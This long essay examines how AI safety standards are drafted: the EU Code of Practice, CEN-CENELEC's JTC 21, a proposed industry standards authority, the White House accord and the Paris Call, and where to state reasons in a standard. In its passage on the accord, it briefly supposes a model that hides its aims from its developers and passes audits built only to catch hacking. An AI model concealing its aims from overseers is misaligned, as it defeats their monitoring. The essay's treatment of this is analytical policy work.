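*Getting to Yes* (1981), Roger Fisher and William Ury's book on negotiation, describes another method, the one-text procedure. A mediator asks each party what it needs and why, then writes a rough draft that nobody is committed to. The parties criticise it but don't propose drafts of their own. The mediator keeps revising the text and asking for criticism until further changes no longer seem to help, then presents a final version for each party to accept or reject.

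With a single draft, each side has to make only one concession, at the end, when it can see everything it is getting in return. If the two sides bring rival drafts, they can fight over every clause, and each concession looks like a defeat.

Fisher and Ury's main example is the Camp David summit of September 1978, where the United States mediated between Egypt and Israel. The Americans listened to both sides, wrote a draft and kept revising it in response to criticism. After 13 days and about 23 drafts, President Jimmy Carter recommended a text that both governments accepted. Egypt wanted sovereignty over the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had occupied since 1967, and Israel wanted security. The agreement returned the land to Egypt and demilitarised large parts of it, so neither government had to adopt the other's reason.

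The procedure has also worked with far more than two parties, although a single text organises the argument without preventing anyone from refusing the result. At the UN conference on the law of the sea, committee chairs produced an "informal single negotiating text" in 1975, and delegations spent years amending it and its successors. The conference still ended with a vote in 1982, which went 130 to 4 with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against.

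This method suits a member in Ben's position, who can tell the mediator privately that he rejects the introduction, and the mediator can quietly remove it. A company worried about lawsuits or an agency with secrets can raise objections the same way. Of the methods in common use, only this one lets the drafter know everyone's reasons while the parties keep them from one another.

A mediator who writes the draft has a lot of power, because they decide which criticisms to act on and the parties may never learn what the others said. Mediators may also have a stake in the outcome. At Camp David, Carter badly wanted an agreement, and Egypt and Israel both depended on American support. There are few neutral candidates to draft AI standards, because most of the people who understand frontier models work for a developer, a regulator or an organisation that one of them funds.

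Outside hosts have nevertheless begun to appear. In December 2026 King Charles presented ten principles for AI, developed from talks with Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions on international affairs, helped facilitate the talks, according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). The principles include the view that "prudence at the frontier is common sense", but they don't prescribe a system of regulation. Finding a neutral host is much easier for a text like that than for one used to determine whose model may be sold.

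### The chairs who wrote the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the best example so far of a single text on AI safety with legal consequences. The AI Act set its deadline at 2 May 2025. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, and they drafted the text throughout. Nearly 1,000 people took part in the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, including model providers, other companies, academics, civil society groups and rightsholders.

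The participants split into four working groups:

- transparency and copyright
- identifying and assessing systemic risks, meaning the large-scale risks of the most capable models
- technical measures to reduce those risks
- governance inside the companies

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and prominent voice on AI risk, chaired the technical group. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the governance group. Participants sent written comments and spoke at online meetings, and the AI Office also invited the model providers to separate workshops with the chairs.

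The chairs published their first draft on 14 November 2024, a second on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025. The final text came out on 10 July, more than two months late but 23 days before model providers' duties took effect. It had three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

The chairs decided what to change after each round. The thousand participants never voted and did not need to reach consensus. Once the Code was finished, the Commission and the member states assessed whether it was adequate, and each provider chose whether to sign it. The Code therefore counted as agreed when the chairs had finished it and the authorities had approved it.

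One provision shows how the chairs used this power. They had to list the systemic risks that providers of the most capable models must assess, and people who cared mainly about fundamental rights wanted discrimination on the list. The first draft included large-scale discrimination, alongside risks such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The second draft narrowed this to illegal discrimination. In the third draft, the chairs took discrimination off the main list and moved risks to fundamental rights to a separate list that providers could consider.

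Civil society groups protested that this made the protection of rights optional. Several politicians who had negotiated the AI Act also complained to the Commission. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the process because it thought the draft neglected people's right to reliable information.

The final Code is a compromise. Signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, along with risks to public health, safety, public security and society as a whole. But discrimination is not among the four named risks they must assess in every case, which are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

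There is a respectable legal argument for that choice. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, whereas a fairly simple hiring tool can discriminate, and the Act has other rules for hiring tools. Still, the change altered the requirement as well as the explanation. A provider must always test for bioweapons but can conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, so people whose main concern was rights lost part of the requirement.

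They also objected to the way the chairs had reached their decisions. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, and the comment period for the second ran over Christmas to 15 January. A large company can assign a legal team to such a text over the holidays, but a small charity may have one person for all its technology work. After the third draft, four months passed without another public version.

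In *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, criticized the separate workshops. They argued that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other providers could speak directly with the chairs, while many other participants in the large online meetings could do little more than vote for questions with an emoji.

The Commission defended the workshops on the grounds that providers would have to apply the Code and that every participant could comment in writing on every draft. This is a fair reason to ask providers what is feasible, but it doesn't explain why a civil society group with a detailed objection shouldn't also get an hour with the chairs.

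Providers were unhappy too. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the draft requirements unworkable in February 2025, and Meta later refused to sign. Complaints from both sides suggest that no single group controlled the drafting, though they don't prove that the chairs got the balance right.

### Why JTC 21 took longer

CEN and CENELEC's AI committee, JTC 21, had a similar task but far more trouble finishing it. In May 2023, the Commission requested harmonised standards for the AI Act by the end of April 2025, a deadline the committee missed by a wide margin. The first standard, EN 18286, gained legal effect almost three and a half years after the request. The Code, by comparison, took less than ten months from the opening meeting to the final text.

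The decision rule is part of the explanation. The chairs of the Code could read a thousand conflicting comments and choose the wording themselves. JTC 21's experts must work through national comments and look for wording that no important interest strongly opposes, and then the national standards bodies vote. The standards must also satisfy the Commission, which can refuse to cite them even if every expert accepts them.

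It would be unfair to blame the whole delay on consensus, because the standards were also harder to write. The Code describes what a handful of large companies should do with their most capable models, while the standards have to work for thousands of firms that make anything from medical devices to software for sorting job applications.

In October 2025 the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up standards work. The organisations could now publish a standard after a successful enquiry vote, without the usual second vote, and small groups of experts would finish the most delayed drafts. EN 18286 entered its public enquiry at the end of that month, and the organisations published it the following July.

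These measures brought JTC 21 somewhat closer to the method used for the Code, with fewer people drafting and fewer chances to stop them, so the choice of drafters matters more. In a 2025 report on the committee, Corporate Europe Observatory calculated that just over half of the members it could identify worked for companies or consultancies, and fewer than one in ten for civil society. A slow procedure with several votes gives an outnumbered consumer group time to find allies. But it also helps anyone who would rather have no standard, because they can delay it by continuing to comment, without openly opposing any requirement.

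### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to write the standards themselves. In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they were planning a standards body without government oversight, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. No credible report of a launch had appeared by early December 2026.

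The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In July he proposed a US-led organisation that would test frontier models before release. It would also slow the industry if needed, Constantin reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026). Hassabis wrote that most of the money would probably have to come from industry, because the body would need excellent staff and a great deal of computing power (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

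His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokerage firms. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves most of its rules. Hassabis wanted federal oversight for the AI body as well. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the three companies did too at first, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The remaining plan is for a similar private body without government backing.

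In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of The Information's reporting, 李 writes that the order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new rules. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. The new body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the body should run tests itself, or how it would divide the work with the US government's testing centre.

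Membership was also undecided, so it is unclear whose agreement a standard would need. 李 reports that the founders did not expect Meta or many developers of open models to face the first round of assessments, but that the standards could cover such developers later if their models became capable enough. The body itself would set the benchmarks for deciding this. A company could therefore be subject to a threshold that its competitors had drawn up.

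Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI systems to banks, telecoms firms and governments, thinks the central issue is who writes the rules. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published on 13 September 2026, its chief executive Aidan Gomez called the big American developers' plans "a cartel by any other name". He doesn't dispute that AI needs guardrails, but he objects to a few dominant companies writing the rules for everyone else, and perhaps also deciding how fast the technology advances.

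Gomez argues from the history of credit ratings. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission gave official status to three rating agencies without publishing criteria for competitors to qualify. The agencies charged the companies whose bonds they rated, and 25 years later there were still only three. They later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. Gomez also cites European carmakers, who won an exemption from competition law in 1985 by arguing that cars were too complex and safety-critical for just anyone to sell and service.

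The comparison with rating agencies holds in one respect, because the new body would decide who may audit AI developers, and those developers would probably pay for it. But the rating agencies were powerful because financial regulation relied on their ratings. A certificate from the Standards Authority would have no such force unless a government, an insurer or a large customer insisted on it. Cohere also has its own commercial interest, since it competes with the companies it is criticising.

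Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation, and warned that it could look like "moat digging" (Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026)). Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers have sued, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow AI development. They built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver.

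The companies have responded more to the general charge than to Cohere. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that industry standards would "complement — not replace — mandatory federal safeguards and democratic oversight" (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*). He also said that OpenAI needed no antitrust waiver for its safety talks with Google and Anthropic, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* describes those talks as apparently separate from any broader agreement to slow development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended coordination as a way to "make sure we have enough time to do this safely" (CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*).

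Lehane's distinction between safety standards and a slowdown is reasonable for many rules, such as a shared form for reporting incidents. It is harder to maintain for the most important rule, that a developer must hold back a model until it passes a test. That rule also slows development, and the companies that wrote the test have an interest in what it measures. Lehane's promise to complement federal law also leaves open whether smaller companies will have a vote.

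Gomez proposes instead that governments and the public find the solutions, in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord (2026), *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). Cohere has since signed the same text as its opponents, joining OpenAI, Anthropic, seven other companies and six governments in backing the Paris call for AI safety and security in November 2026. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies promised to allow some independent testing of their models, and the signatories agreed to develop and follow common technical standards.

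Cohere and its larger rivals accept much the same requirements, at least in general terms, but disagree about who should write the standards. The three founders could test whether that is the real dispute by publishing their rule for approving drafts before they publish any standards. ISO's rule would give every member a vote, and the IETF's would require a chair to answer Cohere's objections even if nobody else shared them. Either rule would make it harder to justify calling the group a "cartel", though neither would help much if only the founders can join.

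### Letting a machine write the draft

Software might be able to draft the text when a neutral drafter is hard to find. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this idea in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). They named their system the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate.

The system works much like the one-text procedure. Each member of a small group, usually about five people, writes an opinion on a question such as whether Britain should lower the voting age. A language model writes many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and the system uses those predictions to hold a simulated election. The members then rate and criticise the leading statements, and the language model writes a revised version.

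More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the experiments, including about 200 whom a specialist organisation had recruited to resemble the wider population. In a direct comparison, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. They also rated the machine's statements clearer and fairer. After the discussions, participants' opinions had moved closer together, and the revised statements gave noticeable weight to the minority's criticisms.

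A preference rate of 56% is a modest win, since 50% would be a tie. The human mediators were also ordinary participants with a cash incentive to do well, not professional drafters. The language model was already old when the paper came out, so the result is weak evidence of how current models would compare with a professional.

The larger problem for standards work is that participants in the experiment could endorse a paragraph on the voting age without having to do anything afterwards. They also had no reason to mislead the system, whereas a company that knew how it weighed criticism could write its comments accordingly. If the system's developer were also a party to the standard, as Google would be, the other parties might reasonably refuse to use the system.

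Later research has moved away from the single statement. In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), Niclas Boehmer, Sara Fish and Ariel Procaccia develop a method that uses a language model to produce a short list of statements. The method aims to represent people proportionally, so that each group large enough to deserve a place on the list gets a statement it supports. This would suit a committee whose members agree on a requirement but not on the reason for it. A single machine-written rationale for Ana, Ben and Carla would probably be bland, and none of them would believe it, but a list could include a reason for each of them without changing the duty to test.

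## Where the reasons go in the document

Ben accepts the duty to test models and objects only to the introduction. Drafters can address his objection by leaving the reasons out, listing several side by side in a preamble, putting them in recitals or an annex that creates no duties, or publishing them in a separate document. The duty to test stays the same whichever they choose, but the choice affects who will sign and how people can use the reasons later.

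### Leaving the reasons out

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence contains almost no reasons. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with six technology executives: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and xAI's Elon Musk. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

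The statement of purpose, which The Western Journal reproduces, is two sentences long. In the first, the signatories say that they want a positive future for Americans and the world, and they leave it to each company to make its own technology safe and earn people's trust. In the second, they say that this starts with internal processes to ensure that the technology "behaves as intended" and to find and fix problems promptly. They then commit each company to four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

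1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of the company's models during training and deployment, and keep the models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. (Alignment means that a model pursues the aims its developer meant it to have.)
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
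4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the signatories accepted that turning the four layers into law might eventually make sense.

The people who signed this have described the danger in very different terms. Amodei said in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Earlier that year, Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the chance of annihilation was about 20%. In 2017, when Zuckerberg was asked about Musk's warnings, he called talk of doomsday "pretty irresponsible", and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding was "limited". By July 2025, Zuckerberg accepted that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns". Huang said in June 2025 that he disagreed with "almost everything"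 Amodei says about AI. Trump called AI "maybe the most dangerous thing out there" in February 2024, but in July 2025 he compared the industry to a "beautiful baby" that the government must not hold back with foolish rules.

All these remarks predate the accord, and some of the speakers may have changed their minds since. But there are signs that the differences persisted. According to Republic World, the White House meeting followed suggestions from technology bosses that developers should slow down or risk losing control, while Zuckerberg and Huang had publicly opposed new rules only weeks before. The day after signing, Zuckerberg wrote that the audits "should give people more confidence" that each company's technology would work as intended. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that he made the same point at the White House. His reason concerns public trust, so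 even someone who expected no catastrophe could give it.

The words "as intended" probably made the agreement possible. Someone who fears that an AI system will escape human control wants it to behave as intended, and so does someone who merely wants to sell a reliable product. Sunstein recommends this kind of modest, low-level reason, and nobody had to concede anything to accept it.

It is unclear who drafted the accord. The White House released it and Trump posted it on Truth Social, but Republic World and Yeni Şafak name only the signatories. The text offers a few weak clues. In the closing sentence the signatories write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which sounds like executives rather than a president, though a White House lawyer could have written it for them. The four layers also resemble how large companies usually arrange financial controls, where managers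 run the controls, internal auditors check them, an outside firm audits the accounts and a board committee oversees everyone, so somebody who knew corporate auditing well probably helped write it.

The problem with leaving out the reasons is clearest in the third layer, where the external auditor has to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". The signatories never agreed on what the controls must achieve. They also didn't choose a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Suppose a company sets up its monitoring to catch only attempted hacking. If the monitoring catches every attempt, the company can pass its audit even though the model has learned to conceal its aims from its developers. Anyone who signed because they feared losing control would regard that as a failure. A shared description of the danger would have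 given the auditor something to measure the controls against.

Brief, general reasons also give people little to argue from later. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a critic who wants to accuse a company of breaking its spirit has only two general sentences to quote.

Some rule-makers don't have this option. The EU's treaties require its legal acts to state the reasons for them, and American agencies that issue regulations must normally publish a concise statement of basis and purpose. If Congress told an agency to turn the four layers into regulations, the agency would have to explain what they were for, and the companies would then have the argument about reasons that they avoided in September.

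### Listing the reasons side by side

The Paris Call for AI safety and security, which governments and AI companies signed on 9 November 2026, has a longer preamble, with reasons that would appeal to almost everyone. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text. The preamble's reasons fall into three groups, though several sentences belong to more than one.

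The first group concerns opportunity. The signatories call advanced AI an unprecedented driver of economic, scientific and social progress, and they want it to be widely available. They also want legal certainty, in the form of "a clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework".

Other passages concern security. They refer to protecting citizens, businesses and institutions, and to a UN Security Council meeting on AI that September.

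The remaining reasons concern shared responsibility. Frontier models cross borders, so their risks do too, and no state, company or international organisation can manage all of those risks alone.

The preamble doesn't name any particular danger. Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control first appear in the commitments, several of which include their own reasons. The table matches the main commitments to the reasons for them.

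| Commitment | Reason attached to the commitment | Support in the preamble |
|---|---|---|
| Build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format | Dangerous misuse; loss of control; results that countries can compare | Opportunity, security, shared responsibility |
| Comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation | Trust among all parties; wider adoption of AI | Opportunity, security |
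| Clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage | Protection for the people harmed; legal certainty for companies | Opportunity, security, shared responsibility |
| Disclose models' capabilities and known risks | None | Opportunity, security |
| Install mechanisms to shut models down | None | Security |
| Share warnings and reports of serious incidents | Stopping harm before it spreads | Security, shared responsibility |
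| Give whistleblowers confidential channels | Concerns about systemic risks | Security |

The commitment on damage shows how the method makes agreement easier. In one sentence, the policy makers recognise a need to protect the people affected and to give AI companies legal certainty "for their economic development". A victims' group could approve of the first reason and a company's lawyers of the second.

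Shutdown mechanisms have the narrowest support because only the security reasons favour them. Developers promised to be able to stop models they control, including during training and internal use, so the commitment covers the unreleased model that Ana, Ben and Carla disagreed about. A party that signed mainly for the economic benefits will find nothing about growth in the text to justify the expense.

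The signatories commit to much less where opportunity and security conflict. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and people can then remove the safeguards its developer trained into it. The text gives both reasons but imposes no duty, since developers only "acknowledge" the risk and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open models for research, innovation and safety.

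President Macron said after the meeting that the participants had "a shared understanding of the situation", according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). He emphasised risks to collective security, while other leaders emphasised different parts of the text. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the British government, under Andy Burnham, linked cooperation on risk to AI's promise in treating cancer and dementia. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed exchanges between countries on assessing risk, and added that states might take different approaches to monitoring models. Each leader could present the Call at home as reflecting their own priorities.

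This becomes a weakness when somebody has to apply the text, because the signatories didn't rank their reasons. If a government asked a developer to suspend a model, the government could fairly cite the responsibility to protect citizens, and the developer could just as fairly cite the responsibility to foster "widespread adoption", which is in the same sentence.

The reasons have little formal weight in any case. Libnanews notes that the French announcement set no timetable and no sanctions. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power, and that it contains no shared limits on risk. Even the official copies of the preamble differ. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy include verification among the areas where the signatories want immediate results,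 but the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits it. The discrepancy is easy to miss and alters no commitment, though lawyers would have to resolve it in a treaty.

A list of reasons can also drive signatories away, because each party must sign the reasons added to please the others. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the statement from an earlier Paris meeting, the AI Action Summit of February 2025. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, the Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The British complained that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on the harder questions of national security. The United States did not sign the 2026 Call either, although its preamble mentions neither diversity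 nor the environment, so shortening the list does not guarantee more signatures.

### Recitals, notes and annexes

Drafters who want to keep the reasons can separate them more firmly from the duties. In EU legislation, the reasons go into recitals, numbered statements that come before the binding articles. The AI Act has 180 recitals and 113 articles. Under the EU institutions' drafting guide, recitals should give concise reasons and contain no rules or political exhortations. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from the provisions that follow it.

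The Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code of Practice follows this layout. It opens with objectives taken from the AI Act, which cover almost every reason a party might have: a working internal market, the uptake of trustworthy AI, the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, and support for innovation. Recitals come next, most of which state a principle that "the Signatories recognise". The chapter then sets out ten commitments, each divided into measures that a provider has to take.

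One recital concerns proportionality, the principle that a provider's effort should match the size of the risk, which will appeal to a developer who fears excessive paperwork. Someone who worries about catastrophe will prefer the recital on the precautionary principle, which supports action against serious risks even when the scientific evidence is incomplete. The two principles could conflict over a particular model, but the recitals don't require a provider to act on either of them alone. A company can therefore sign a chapter that mentions precaution without taking on an open-ended duty to be cautious.

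But these recitals require more of a company than a statute's recitals do. Legislators write the reasons for a law, and a company can obey the law while thinking the reasons are nonsense. A company that signs the Code also signs statements of what "the Signatories recognise". This is a mild form of endorsement, but Ben would still have to decide whether he could accept it.

Recitals fail when negotiators use them for demands that they could not get into the binding part. The party that lost can present the recital to its supporters as a success, but the party that won knows that it creates no duty, and those supporters may later feel cheated. A recital can also read more like an instruction than a reason. In the recital on precaution, the chairs added that identifying risks should take account of where research and adoption are heading, and a cautious compliance officer would probably follow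 that. Negotiators have another motive to fight over recitals because they help people interpret unclear commitments.

Technical standards have a stricter version of the same division. The drafting rules in Part 2 of the *ISO/IEC Directives* distinguish normative text, which contains the standard's provisions, from informative text, which helps readers understand or use the standard. The introduction is informative, so drafters may use it to explain what prompted the work but must not put requirements in it. Notes and examples can't contain requirements either. Annexes may be either kind, and drafters must print "(normative)" or "(informative)" under each one's title.

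A standard on outside testing might look like this:

| Part | Status | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Informative | Developers can overlook faults in their own models. |
| Clause 5 | Normative | The developer shall let an independent party test each model before release. |
| Annex A | Informative | Outside tests may help to detect loss of control, to find weaknesses that hackers could exploit, and to reassure buyers. |

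An auditor would check clause 5 and could not fail a company for disagreeing with Annex A. The introduction now contains only the reason that all three members share, which resolves Ben's objection to it. His own reason is in the annex beside the others, and the wording "may help" means he does not have to assert that runaway AI is a real prospect.

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI work, has a similar annex. Its informative Annex C lists objectives an organisation might have when managing AI risks, including accountability, fairness, privacy, safety, security and environmental impact. Organisations choose the ones that apply to them. A hospital and a bank can therefore run the same kind of management system for different purposes, and the committee did not have to decide which purpose was best.

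This division works well partly because labels show readers which parts of a standard are requirements, whereas in a political declaration they have to work out which sentences are promises. It also limits what an opponent can gain by disputing the reasons, since deleting all of Annex A would leave the duty unchanged.

But informative text can matter a lot in practice. Harmonised European standards have an informative annex, usually called Annex ZA, that shows which clauses correspond to which legal requirements. It creates no duty, but companies and authorities rely on it to see how far the presumption of conformity extends. Auditors may also treat an informative list as a checklist, because asking about every item is easier than judging what a particular company needs. If that happened with Annex A, a developer would have to explain why its tests left out loss of control, even though clause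 5 doesn't mention it.

The opposite risk is that people who buy a standard to comply with it will read only the normative clauses. A company that knows the duty but not its purpose can satisfy it with a useless test. The Directives don't solve this problem, so drafters have to write clause 5 well enough that it works for someone who never reads the annex.

### Publishing the reasons separately

The International Accounting Standards Board, which writes the accounting rules that companies follow in most of the world, publishes its reasons for each major standard in a "Basis for Conclusions", which accompanies the standard but is not part of it. A company preparing its accounts has to follow the standard but can ignore the Basis.

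These documents usually open with the admission that "Individual Board members gave greater weight to some factors than to others." The board is telling readers that its members agreed on the rule but not fully on the reasons. Drafters of AI standards could copy that admission. Board members who voted against a standard can also publish their dissent.

The Basis for IFRS 2, for example, answers objections to the standard one at a time. The standard, from 2004, requires companies to record an expense when they pay employees in shares or share options, and many companies hated the idea. Some had argued that a company that hands out options spends no cash and so has no expense. The board replied that companies also spend no cash when they issue shares in exchange for other goods and services, yet they record what they receive. Others had warned that the rule would discourage companies from offering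 options and so harm the economy. The board answered that accounts should report what has happened, and that leaving out a real expense to encourage a particular kind of pay would mislead investors.

An opponent might reject both answers, but could no longer say that the board had ignored the question. An IETF chair likewise tries to show objectors during the drafting that their objections have been considered. The Basis shows this years later to people who took no part in the drafting, without lengthening the rule.

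For the committee with three members, an entry might read:

> The committee considered loss of control, cyberattacks and buyers' trust as reasons for outside testing. Members weighed these reasons differently, and some rejected one or more of them, but all supported the requirement.

Every sentence there is true, and Ana, Ben and Carla could each approve it without voting for a reason they reject.

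A Basis is not binding, but accountants and auditors read it to learn what problem the board was trying to solve. It can have less weight once a standard moves into another legal system. For example, the EU turns international accounting standards into law by publishing them in its own regulations, but it leaves out the Basis, so the reasons are still available but are not part of the law that European companies must follow.

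The method needs an author whom everyone accepts. The accounting board has permanent members, paid staff and public meetings, so it can give a credible account of its own reasoning. A coalition that met once in Paris has none of these. If one signatory wrote the Basis, the others might suspect it of rewriting the agreement in its own favour. If all of them had to approve the Basis, they would have to negotiate a second text longer than the first. The accounting board also tends to add to an old Basis instead of rewriting it, so readers can end up studying arguments for a rule that has since changed. AI standards will change more often than most accounting rules, so their readers would face this problem more often.

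### Hidden disagreement and reopened bargains

The case for including reasons is mainly that the public needs them. Someone who reads the White House accord sees a president and six rival executives agreeing on safety, and may well assume that they agree about the danger. Voters deciding whether voluntary controls are enough would want to know that one signatory saw a one-in-four chance of disaster and that another rejected almost everything he said. Leaving the reasons out also makes the accord hard to judge afterwards, because the right test depends on its purpose. A survey could show whether it had reassured customers, but not whether it had helped prevent a loss of control.

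This objection has less force against the accord than against many other texts, because its signatories talk about AI constantly and their disagreements are easy to look up. It matters more for parties that rarely explain themselves in public, such as security agencies and national standards bodies. If the document doesn't include their reasons for supporting a particular clause, few outsiders will ever learn them.

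The case against stating reasons is that the parties can lose an agreement they already have, as Ana, Ben and Carla would if they had to vote on their reasons first. The February 2025 statement is evidence of this danger, though imperfect, because the American objections are known only from reports and a government may have motives it doesn't mention.

Reopening a bargain can be worthwhile, however. The people who protested when discrimination came off the EU Code's main list of risks were defending a duty, not just arguing about philosophy. If a party asks for different tests as soon as it hears why the others want the proposed ones, the parties had not yet agreed on the requirement, and it is better to find that out before a developer has trained the model.

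The two arguments are also easier to reconcile than they look, because the risk comes from making the parties endorse reasons jointly. Each party can instead publish its own reasons under its own name, and no other party has to endorse them. Zuckerberg's post about public confidence did the accord no visible harm, and Amodei could have published a much darker one on the same day. But these statements are voluntary, so the parties whose reasons are least known are the least likely to write them.

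A coalition could therefore settle the requirement first and then give every signatory a month to publish a page on why it signed. The host would collect the pages. A company that feared a lawsuit, or an agency that had secrets to protect, would write a bland page or none. The host could offer them the accounting board's solution, which is to record, without names, that some signatories gave weight to a particular danger. Ben could write that he signed to stop hackers and thinks the rest is science fiction, and Ana would not have to agree with him.

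## Wording a requirement so that it can be checked without its reason

An auditor who never reads Annex A should still be able to tell whether a developer has complied with clause 5: "The developer shall let an independent party test each model before release." She can't with the current wording, because she wouldn't know whether a sister company counts as independent, whether an afternoon's testing is enough, or which documents would prove that a test took place. She could fill these gaps by asking what the test is for, but Ana, Ben and Carla would give her three different answers.

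New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a state law on frontier models that takes effect on 1 January 2027, is a better pattern to follow. Its reporting duty, set out in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), has six parts, and clause 5 lacks some of them.

| Part | RAISE reporting duty | Clause 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A frontier developer | The developer |
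| Verb | Shall report | Shall let an independent party test |
| Object | Any critical safety incident (a defined term) involving its frontier models | Each model |
| Condition | The developer has determined that an incident occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe so | None |
| Evidence | A report with the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use | None |
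| Deadline | 72 hours | Before release |

Two officials could apply the New York duty without discussing why the state wants these reports. Even if one feared hackers and the other runaway AI, both would check the same form and date.

Clause 5 mainly needs an evidence requirement and a definition of "independent". Its drafters could require a signed report with the tester's name, the model version and the dates. To define independence, they could borrow from California, where a new law creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. If clause 5 required a tester from that registry, the auditor would only have to look up the tester's name, but the other parties would be letting California decide who is independent.

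### Shall, should and may

A guide from ANSI, the American standards body, advises drafters to be clear about what they want to express before they choose the verb. In ISO and IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement, which anyone who claims conformity must follow without deviation. "Should" marks a recommendation. Under ISO/IEC (2004), drafters can use it to recommend one of several possibilities without excluding the others, or to say that a course of action is "preferred but not necessarily required". "May" gives permission within the limits of the document.

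Internet engineers use a different set of words, which Scott Bradner defined in the 1997 memo RFC 2119.

| | ISO/IEC | RFC 2119 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | "Shall" | "MUST" or "SHALL" |
| Recommendation | "Should": preferred, but not required | "SHOULD": a party may depart from it for a valid reason, after weighing the consequences |
| Permission | "May" | "MAY": truly optional |
| Use of "must" | For constraints from outside the standard, such as a law | For an absolute requirement |

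Capitalization matters in texts that follow RFC 2119. Guidelines from OASIS, which publishes standards for software and data, discuss an example in which a lower-case "must" only describes the intended effect, while an upper-case "MUST" creates a requirement. Members of a committee of telecoms engineers and management consultants could easily read the same "must" differently, so the committee should choose one set of words and name it at the start of the standard.

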